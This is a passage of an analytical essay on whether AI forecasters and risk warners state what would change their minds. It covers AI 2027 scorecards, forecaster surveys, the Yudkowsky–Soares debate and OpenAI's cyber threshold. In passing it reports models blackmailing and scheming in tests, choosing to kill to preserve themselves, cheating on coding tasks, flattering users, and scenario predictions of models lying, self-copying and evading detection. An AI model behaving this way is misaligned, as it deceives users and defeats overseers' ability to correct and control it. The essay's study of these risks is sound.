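The first two figures, both from Todd, point in opposite directions. Three working weeks is 20 times as long as six hours, so at one doubling every four months, AI would need about another year and a half to reach three weeks. The authors had warned that task length would become harder to measure, but had not said what they would conclude if the measures disagreed.

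The third measure was decisive in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the scenario.

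In the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%. One of the main reasons for the longer forecasts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) was that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would help before full automation, and that revision was in the wrong direction. All the authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

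### How far one estimate should move a forecast

METR's estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

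If METR was ten times as likely to report such a result when AI really was speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times, someone who had trusted the 4% should have raised it to 29%. Lifland and colleagues instead treated METR's estimate as correct. They reran the model and kept only the runs that matched the estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for AI able to replace the best researchers. In their defence, the surprise was also evidence that the model was wrong, and simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

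The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but explains his second thoughts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of faster progress, but did not rule out growth in the compute used for experiments. Doubling that growth could by itself speed up progress by 1.24 times. Tadepalli had also relied on a model in which AI made each researcher seven times as fast, and later realised this implied that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically answered that they would give up 40% of their team, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and about 1.1 times for overall progress.

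Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. If he is right, events are probably still behind the scenario's timeline, and the November forecasts moved too far.

### Predictions about misbehaviour and harm

So far the scores have been about speed. The 2025 part of the scenario also contains five predictions about misbehaviour or misuse, all for late 2025, and the authors graded them in words:

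| Prediction | Grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model trained to write code is also a good hacker | Very strong when helping people, unclear when working alone |
| It could give terrorists substantial help with bioweapons | On track |
| It often tells researchers what they want to hear | No separate grade |
| In a few staged tests it lies, for example to hide that it failed a task | No separate grade |
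| In real use, there are no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Possibly wrong |

The possible counterexample to the last one came in July 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors were unsure how much it counted, because users had partly prompted it.

None of the five predictions is a good test of whether AI will turn against people. Two are about what people could do by misusing AI, one is that AI's behaviour will improve, and the other two describe faults that researchers had already seen by April 2025. *AI 2027* could have predicted how often models would deceive their users in a named test, but it did not. Such a prediction could be graded before any disaster, so a reader who commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* was too pessimistic in thinking that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

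At least one of Kokotajlo's predictions of harm has failed. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, AI propaganda was a serious problem, but he has since acknowledged that it "hasn't been as effective as feared".

The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) gives a more worrying assessment. It rates 27 of the 53 scenario predictions it follows as confirmed, ahead or on track, and its maintainer thinks risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in spring 2026. He counts this as a year early because the scenario gives such skills to a model in early 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the same finding with the scenario's passage about a good hacker in late 2025, which would make it a few months late.

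The tracker's categories are also generous. A prediction can be "behind", "emerging" or "not yet testable", but there is no category for one that turned out false.

FutureSearch had helped with the original forecasts and was the most sceptical of the groups involved. After a year it moved its median for superhuman programming from 2032 to 2031 and raised its probability for the later parts of the story. Some of the matches it draws between the scenario and real events are loose. For example, it compares a fictional company's sidelining of employees who sympathise with AI safety to the US government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic. With so many passages and so much news, a reader could find a few such parallels for almost any story about AI.

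### Two years of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A scorecard from mid-2026 grades eight of its predictions. The scorecard's maintainer also posted a summary in the comments on *How did Leo do?*, an earlier evaluation.

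| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work; computing power and algorithms improve at the stated rates; investment heads towards $1 trillion |
| Wrong | Freely available models fade, leaving the US with a lasting lead |
| Open | AI does a researcher's job by 2027; the US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early | An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029; superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

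The scorecard states what would reverse each verdict, which is rare. The maintainer graded Aschenbrenner's prediction about free models as wrong because they were three to six months behind the best private ones. The verdict will return to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Aschenbrenner was right under a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay private. The maintainer chose the broader reading because the essay's case for guarding American AI secrets depends on it, and admitted that this choice affected the verdict.

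These rules apply to the person grading the essay and don't show what would change Aschenbrenner's mind. The tally also leaves out revenue. In the earlier evaluation, revenue was his clearest miss, because he had predicted $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure then was $60 billion. None of the eight predictions is about AI misbehaving or causing an accident.

### What larger groups of forecasters got right

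A scenario's score means more beside other people's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field and worried about AI:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |
| Professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
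| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity, which forecasters had given a 60% chance, for autonomy (65%), and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (only 30%). A fourth question, about persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category. These were the survey questions most closely related to harm, but their outcomes depended on OpenAI's ratings of its own models.

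Forecasts for 2026 underestimated progress by much more. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the same mathematics problems by the end of 2026, higher than most other forecasts, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd judges *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although he relies on its authors' own score of 70% to 90%. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

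Some individuals' forecasts were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one the following September. The State of AI Report, which has published yearly predictions since 2018, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its predictions were made without probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether 33 hits out of 69 is a good record.

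### Does being right about speed make the danger more likely?

Speed matters to the argument for danger because safety research takes time. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align AI that could replace their researchers, and that using it to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects that everyone will probably die if AI begins to improve itself this soon. Paul Christiano, who had been less confident than Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad, now warns of a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

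Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that AI will surpass the best AI researchers by the end of 2027, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it does and 8% if it takes longer. The overall risk is 11.6%. If the November evidence raises the 30% to 70%, the overall risk rises to 16.4%. This update is legitimate, but it depends entirely on the belief that faster progress is more dangerous, which the evidence did not test. Someone who puts the risk at 1% either way should stay at 1%.

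The case against going further is that people who expect fast, well-behaved AI would have predicted the same benchmarks and revenue, so the likelihood ratio between their view and the pessimists' is close to 1. METR treated acceleration and catastrophic risk as separate questions. On the day it reported the acceleration, it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, although it thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

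Tadepalli also points out that people who expect superintelligence to take decades often argue that AI will struggle in fields where data are hard to collect, and that faster AI research is little evidence either way. The scenario also needs AI to acquire particular goals. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors gave the goals in their story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, though other goals could be dangerous too.

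Accuracy about the speed of AI progress also doesn't seem to make someone a better judge of its danger. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

The scenario's next test is more relevant and comes in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model might be able to break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. Such a finding would show only that AI could survive on its own. FutureSearch could easily imagine that by then somebody would catch a model trying to copy itself or pursue its own goals. An unprompted attempt in ordinary use would be much better evidence of danger than any benchmark score, because people who expect well-behaved AI would not have predicted it.

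## How often warners and AI developers state what would change their minds

The *AI 2027* forecasters named the measures they would watch during 2026, which seems unusual among people who warn about AI. Nobody knows how unusual, because no study seems to have counted, in a defined set of warnings about AI or any other hazard, how often the warner named a finding that would make them less confident.

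### What a sound count would need

Researchers would first need a list of warnings chosen without regard to whether they state criteria, such as every warning of a global catastrophe in ten newspapers over one year. Picking well-known cases would not work, because people remember the warnings that came true or failed badly. They would then need a rule for what counts as a criterion. For example, "I would relax if somebody solved alignment" names a finding, but a stranger could not tell whether it had happened. Two people would need to apply the rule separately and report how often they agreed.

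Anyone counting stated criteria would also have to decide where to look. A scientist who gives no criterion in a newspaper article may have given one in an interview, so counting only articles would understate how many people have criteria. The list should also include reassurances. If experts who call a hazard negligible name criteria just as rarely, the omission is not specific to people who warn.

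The sample can be fairly small. If the researchers found no criteria in 59 randomly chosen warnings, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all warnings on their list had any. If they checked only ten and found none, the true share could still be as high as 26%.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) registered a plan to have two people code each paper in a random sample of at least 30 on AI alignment. So far Navaie has coded ten papers, without a second coder. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Navaie did not check whether the papers said what would overturn their conclusions, which is harder to write than a list of limitations, but most of the method could be used to study this.

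Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did a much larger study, *Why They Disagree*, using several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into 1,943 conclusions and their premises. Of the conclusions, 209 were about existential risk from AI, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and about what AI could do at the time. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

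Evidence can bear on both questions, so both men could have named criteria. Koçak and colleagues did not count how many speakers did. Someone could adapt their method to find out, but should count only the criteria that speakers stated themselves. The language models in the study also filled in premises that speakers had left unsaid, in the arguments for 76% of the conclusions. That is reasonable for mapping a debate, but a speaker is not committed to a criterion that a model supplied.

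### An audit of AI companies' own reports

The closest thing to a direct count covers AI companies' safety reports on new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for the parts of these reports that cover tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and set 28 criteria. One criterion is whether the company gives "falsification" conditions for its conclusions and states whether it pre-registered them. Others cover whether the company states which test results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether it predicts how its models will perform in the near future.

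Suppose a company concludes that its model can't give a novice serious help with making a virus. It could add that it will withdraw this conclusion if an outside team using better prompts gets the model to outscore virologists on a named test within three months of release. Readers would then know what to look for, and the company could not easily dismiss such a result.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent their findings to the companies for comment.

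None of the three reports gave concrete falsification conditions. This was one of seven criteria that no report met. The others included giving an example question and fully describing how the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model.

Three reports are too few to estimate a rate. If the researchers had picked them at random, finding none that met the criterion would be compatible with a true share of up to 63%. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available, and some other companies had published no report at all for their leading models, so the share across the industry was probably very low. The three companies wrote their reports before the standard existed, so they had not ignored it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write the standard, so an audit by people with no stake in it would be more convincing. No later audit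 of this criterion seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether companies have improved since.

One example from the audit shows that a falsification condition has to specify which form of a test will be used. OpenAI gave o3 the virology test in a form that asks for a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio later ran both models on a harder form that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A company that had promised to think again "if the new model does better on the virology test" could have decided that the condition was met or that it wasn't, depending on which form it used. OpenAI can't be blamed for using the single-answer form, because SecureBio recommended the harder one only after OpenAI's report came out.

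Companies usually publish these reports when they release a model and argue that releasing it is safe enough, so the missing criteria are usually ones that would count against a claim of safety. A company that says its model is safe to release has at least as much reason as a critic who disagrees to say what result would change its mind, because the company can run the tests itself.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

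Barnett and colleagues made the best-known complaint about missing criteria, against the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's central claim is that AI trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them once it is powerful enough.

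Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable prediction about the weaker systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They do not ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence itself, since none exists. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, then maintained that their theory had allowed for it all along.

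Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the evidence must be limited because engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone. The same methods then have to work on AI strong enough to do so, and if they fail there will be no second attempt.

Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between those two conditions. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which developers will find and correct faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a gradual transition would help. They compare the situation to enslaving young dragons, which will turn on their owners once grown, however slowly they grow.

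People can still test the argument about having only one try by checking earlier steps. If methods that work on weak AI tend to fail on strong AI, they should already be failing fairly often as each generation of models replaces the last. Yudkowsky and Soares could name a safety method that works on a current model and predict that it will fail on a much more capable successor by a given date. If such methods kept working through several large jumps in ability, Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident, though they could reasonably say that the final jump will be different in kind.

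### The evidence the two authors cite

The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real models:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter users excessively after an update.
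- Chatbots drove some users into delusion or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases are exactly what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, and that the cases contradict the idea that it is easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare and entirely human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter.

Both points can be true. The six cases are good evidence against the claim that making AI nice would be easy. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between the view that models have alien drives and the view that they copy human faults, since either view would lead people to expect cheating and flattery.

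Anyone who knew the field could also have safely predicted cheating. A reader of the essay cited a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Yudkowsky began writing about the dangers of AI only later, so the fact that he expected this kind of fault does not show special insight.

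Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour differently. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies train them to seem friendly. They are partly right, since almost everyone would expect a model to seem friendly after such training. But by Bayes' rule, if seeing certain episodes raises confidence in a theory, not seeing them should lower it. Suppose a person is 50% confident that AIs have alien drives, and thinks episodes like the six above are 90% likely in a given year if they do and 30% likely if they don't. Seeing such episodes should raise that person's confidence to 75%, and a year without any should lower it to 12.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares's list would be much stronger evidence if they had published figures like these before the episodes happened.

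### What defenders say, and what sceptics leave out

Several readers of the essay thought its demand for evidence was misplaced. One argued that people have to judge the argument by its logic, because there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to be absent or easy to correct until AI is very capable. The same reader complained that when researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory, critics call it artificial. This complaint is reasonable, and critics can address it by saying beforehand which demonstration they would accept. Another reader pointed out that an AI's preferences would not need to be alien to be dangerous, because a single human with that much power would be frightening too.

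Barnett and colleagues do not name a finding that would make them more worried either, but their confidence that developers can correct faults as they go implies one. If developers found a serious fault, announced that they had fixed it, and saw it return in a worse form in each stronger model, that would count heavily against the essay's optimism. One sceptic commenting on the essay put the chance of a single AI or person dominating everyone else within ten years at less than 0.001%, and called the figure a guess. The sceptic offered to bet, which goes further than most people in the debate, but listed no findings that would raise the estimate.

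In an online version of the same dispute years earlier, one participant argued that two theories that predict the same things for the next few years can't be tested against each other in that time, so the charge of being untestable applies equally to both. The participant thought that people worried about AI had made risky predictions compared with most of the public, such as that AI would arrive within their lifetimes and act as an agent instead of a tool, but had made none compared with someone who expected the same AI and thought it would turn out well.

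The opponent in that exchange had a point. Someone who is more than 99% sure of disaster because they understand intelligence deeply should be able to predict something about intelligence that other people don't expect, just as someone who warns of an asteroid can say where in the sky to look.

Someone who is very confident that AI will escape control may be unable to say how, but should still be able to describe what trouble would look like halfway there. Similarly, anyone can be sure that a beginner will lose to a chess champion without predicting a single move. But they would also expect the beginner to be in visible trouble by the middle of the game, and would start to doubt their forecast if the beginner was winning.

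### Criteria that individuals have put on record

In June 2023, while the investor Marc Andreessen was arguing that fears of extinction from AI were unscientific, one of his supporters asked what evidence would make worried people drop those fears. Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects disaster by default, named three developments that would substantially lower his estimate of the risk: better control of current models, especially at the first attempt; an understanding of what happens inside them; and a clearly less intelligent system aligning a clearly more intelligent one without outside help. He gave no thresholds or dates, and admitted that he could not think of a single safe and plausible experiment that would bring his estimate below 1%.

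A commenter then said they would be convinced that the risk was below 1% if AI became able to write non-trivial scientific papers in physics and mathematics and people were not all dead within six months.

This is an unusually bold commitment, with an observation, a time limit and a final credence. The reasoning was that an AI that could write a mediocre but correct paper for $50, instead of $10,000 of a graduate student's time, would suddenly make research 200 times cheaper. Decades of progress, including on AI safety, would then happen in months, so people would soon be either dead or safe.

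Other participants thought the commenter would be updating far too much. The first AI to write papers might be slow, or produce only a few good ideas among many plausible but worthless ones, and the danger would come later. One asked whether the commenter really gave such a delay less than a 1% chance. This is the right question because someone who starts at 50% should fall below 1% only if a world headed for disaster would have had about a 1% chance or less of surviving those six months.

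Participants in the same discussion had trouble with the wording. The commenter rejected one proposed example because it was not a physics or mathematics paper and the AI had received too much help. Another participant found "non-trivial" too vague to argue with, and contrasted it with the clearer standard of a paper, written purely by AI, that solves a Millennium Prize problem. The commenter agreed that the word was subjective and explained that the papers should build on one another, as human research does.

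AI has now met even the stricter version, because OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. If the six months began then, they end on 8 March 2027. Under the original wording they began earlier, and may already have run out, but nobody can say when they began without an agreed judge. The commenter doesn't seem to have announced a new estimate. If people are still alive on that date, the commenter's rule requires an estimate below 1%, although the people who objected in 2023 would be right to call that an overreaction.

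At about the same time, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an interviewer three signs that would be reasons to slow down, rather than to change a risk estimate. They were models improving in ways that OpenAI did not fully understand, significant disruption to society, and too little progress on alignment for the abilities expected from the next training run. Critics immediately asked whether all three had already happened. Altman had set no level for any of them, so he could answer either way. The reason for OpenAI's 11-day pause in 2026 was not on his list.

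People who doubted rapid progress have also changed their minds in public. One person who lost a bet after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored surprisingly well now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not. The bet left no doubt that they had lost, but they said it was not the main reason they changed their mind.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have made a different kind of promise, called an **if-then commitment**, in which a company agrees to do something specific if it observes a named capability or event. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates models against two thresholds, High and Critical, and must put stronger safeguards in place when a model reaches either one.

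A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is much more specific than Altman's three signs, but it sets no numbers. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

OpenAI also judges whether its safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

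The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has now been fully tested. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had concluded this only the night before. The company later said that it would first limit access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, then extend it to more people working on defence.

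OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level, and reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use.

The commitment worked in some ways. OpenAI had defined the threshold more than a year earlier, told the public within a day of concluding that Astra might have crossed it, and tightened its safeguards. Without the framework, it could have described the same test results as an impressive advance in programming. It is less clear how much the threshold restrained the company, because it released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

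Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The older limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the Critical rating describes what a model can do, so Astra's release would not necessarily have violated the old rule. To know whether it would have, outsiders would need OpenAI's estimate of Astra's remaining risk on the old scale.

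OpenAI made this change 16 months before it announced that a model might be Critical, so it did not move the threshold after seeing Astra's results. But the exception for rivals weakens the commitment when it would matter most, with several companies close to the same dangerous ability. The same revision dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks, so it no longer has a threshold that a model could cross. OpenAI calls the framework a "living document" and expects to keep revising it.

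A threshold starts a prepared action, like the trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg suggested for the swine flu programme. People can learn from it what a company will do, but not how worried the company is. The two don't always match, as in METR's review of Anthropic's July models.

The thresholds also define what would make a company more careful, but not what would show that its safeguards had failed or that a threshold was set too low. For Astra, OpenAI could have stated how likely it thought a major cyberattack using the model was in the first year, and what number or severity of attacks would make it withdraw access. Outsiders could then have begun checking in September.

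## Why warners leave the criteria out

Warners who say what finding would lower their estimate of a risk help everyone who has to judge the warning, but often get little in return. Most of the reasons for leaving out such a criterion concern who takes the blame, who might misuse it and how well anyone understands the hazard.

### Unequal blame

Missing a disaster usually draws more blame than raising a false alarm. Engineers therefore set alarm thresholds very low, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, so most alarms are false.

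A warner has a similar incentive. In the earlier worked example, the warner's credence fell from 20% to about 6.7% when the expected sign did not appear. Suppose the public would give a warner 100 units of blame for standing down before a disaster, 5 for keeping up a warning that came to nothing, and 10 more for breaking a promise to stand down. Once the sign has failed to appear, the choices look like this:

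| What the warner does | Blame if the disaster comes (6.7%) | Blame if it does not (93.3%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a criterion and stands down | 100 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Named a criterion but keeps warning | 0 | 15 | 14.0 |
| Named nothing and keeps warning | 0 | 5 | 4.7 |

Leaving the criteria out is the best choice for the warner, though not necessarily for anyone else. If precautions cost the public a fifth of what they would save in a disaster, they are not worth keeping when the probability of disaster is 6.7%.

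The result depends on the warner receiving little blame for a false alarm. Once that blame exceeds about seven units, standing down becomes the better choice. An official who has ordered a long evacuation, as on Guadeloupe in 1976, would probably face much more blame than that.

Contrary to another of the table's assumptions, a warner can lower the estimate and still recommend precautions. The warner could promise to lower it to 6.7% and add that precautions would still be worthwhile at that level. If a missed disaster would do far more harm than a needless precaution, it makes sense to act on a small probability, but that doesn't justify hiding what would lower it further. However, the public may take any reduction to mean that the danger has passed.

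### Looking well informed

Forecasters also care about appearing talented. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models what happens when clients judge a forecaster's talent by comparing the forecast with the outcome.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's own research indicates 4%. If the two estimates are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who trust her to be honest will infer that her research indicated 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects her research to look one percentage point too high. She would look better if clients thought her research had indicated 3%, and she can make them think so by forecasting 2.5%.

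Clients eventually notice this, and then they can no longer tell from her forecast what her research found. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters in this position give forecasts that are less precise than honest ones, but unbiased.

They get a different result for contests in which the most accurate forecaster wins the whole prize. A correct forecast is worth more if few rivals made it, so forecasters exaggerate how their forecasts differ from the others. Studies of professional forecasters' errors fit this second theory better.

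Both theories could apply to people who warn of disasters. Those trying to get noticed have a reason to exaggerate, and those with a reputation to protect have a reason to be vague. But in the model, everyone eventually sees the outcome, whereas preventive action may keep anyone from learning whether a warning was right. A warner who names no precursors may therefore never be tested, which makes vagueness even safer than it is for an economist. Vagueness stops being safe if readers learn to discount warnings that nobody can check.

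### Explaining away a failed prediction

A warner who names a criterion may still not honour it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this by asking political experts how likely various events were if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He used their answers to calculate how far each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known. Experts whose predictions failed generally changed their minds less than he had calculated they should.

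Experts whose predictions failed often had an explanation, according to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. They said that the prediction was right but the timing was off, that it had nearly come true, or that they had been unlucky. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they really had.

Any of these excuses can be true. The Parkfield earthquake, for example, did come late. But an expert who blames bad timing for failures and never credits it for successes will become overconfident. Tetlock's results suggest that a written commitment is not enough to make people change their minds. The written commitments did let him measure how far people fell short of them, which he could not have done from their memories.

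### How opponents used a 17-year figure

Opponents can also turn a scientist's words into a criterion that the scientist never stated. In *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011) calculated how long a satellite temperature record must be before human-caused warming stands out from natural variation. They found ten years too short. In one dataset, ten-year trends between 1979 and 2010 ranged from 0.05°C of cooling per decade to 0.44°C of warming. The 20-year trends all showed warming, from 0.15°C to 0.25°C per decade. The team concluded that scientists need at least 17 years of data, and a press release, *Separating signal and noise in climate warming* (2011), publicised the figure.

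Christopher Monckton, a British campaigner against climate policy, treated this minimum as a test of the theory. In late 2013 he announced that one satellite record had shown no warming for exactly 17 years, the period "specified by Ben Santer as showing the models got it wrong" (reposted in *Warmist Are Still Wrong No Global Warming for 17 years 3 months* (2013)). Santer had not specified this. A record shorter than 17 years can't reliably reveal a human effect, but that doesn't mean 17 flat years would disprove one. The blog HotWhopper (2013) had already pointed out in June that Monckton was misrepresenting the paper.

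Monckton's starting month moved from November to September 1996 when another month of data arrived, so he seems to have picked whichever start gave the longest flat period. His window also began shortly before the very strong El Niño of 1997 and 1998, which warmed the early years and flattened the trend.

Others used the number more loosely. Hollingsworth (2013), in *Climate Scientist*, reported John Christy's finding of no "statistically significant" warming for 17 years. This is a weaker claim, because real warming can fall short of statistical significance in a noisy record. At a hearing he held in December 2015, Senator Ted Cruz argued that 18 years of satellite data had falsified the climate models.

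In *A Response to the "Data or Dogma?" hearing*, Santer and Mears conceded that the models had shown more warming than the satellites over those years. They gave several possible reasons, including errors in the satellite record and in the volcanic and solar data used in the models. They also argued that if the models were three times too sensitive to greenhouse gases, as Cruz's side claimed, they would have got the warming of the twentieth century and the cooling after large eruptions badly wrong, and they had not. This is a good disconfirmation criterion, but it would have been more useful if they had stated it in 2011, before the argument started.

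Monckton set his own criterion in a piece reposted in *Satellites* (2016), proposing that 20 years without warming should lead to the abolition of the UN's climate bodies and the arrival of "the prosecutors". He named no concession he would make if warming resumed. Warming did resume, and the ten warmest years on record have all come since 2010, according to Skeptical Science's *What has global warming done since 1998?* Monckton later announced a new pause of seven and a half years, a claim Science Feedback rated misleading.

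The episode shows that a warner has reason to fear misquotation, but Santer was misquoted even though he had named no criterion. If he had named one, with a dataset, a start date, a trend and the credence he would hold afterwards, Monckton would have had less room to invent his own. Naming one would still have been risky, because a trend can fall below any threshold by chance, and his opponents would then have had an accurate quotation to use.

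Some opponents would not have accepted any evidence. In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, disputed the science in public although its own advisers had written that the basis for the greenhouse effect "should not be denied". RealClimate (2009) quotes the advice while defending a newspaper report on the affair. No criterion could have persuaded the coalition, because its opposition did not depend on disagreement about the evidence, but a legislator who had heard both sides could still have used one.

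### Money, loyalty and the courts

A warner may depend on the hazard for their income. Most of the evidence on this comes from finance, where researchers have found bias in the forecasts of stock analysts who gain from their clients' decisions. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) therefore treats bias as a third motive alongside reputation and competition. By analogy, a research group that lives on grants for studying a danger has a reason not to say what evidence would end the grants. A company that sells the dangerous product has the opposite interest, but just as good a reason not to name criteria. No study seems to have tested whether either financial interest makes people less likely to name them.

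The evidence on group loyalty is also indirect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, each camp's top crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Anyone who relies on their peers in this way will be reluctant to go first, and colleagues may take a published list of reasons for doubt as a sign of weak commitment.

Legal risk also discourages warners from stating disconfirmation criteria. After the L'Aquila earthquake, the only conviction that survived appeal was for false reassurance, and a statement such as "we will worry less if the tremors stop" is closer to reassurance than a bare warning. Lawyers could reduce the legal risk by insisting on a probability, since "the risk will then be 1%, not zero" is much harder to present as a promise of safety.

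### Good reasons for leaving them out

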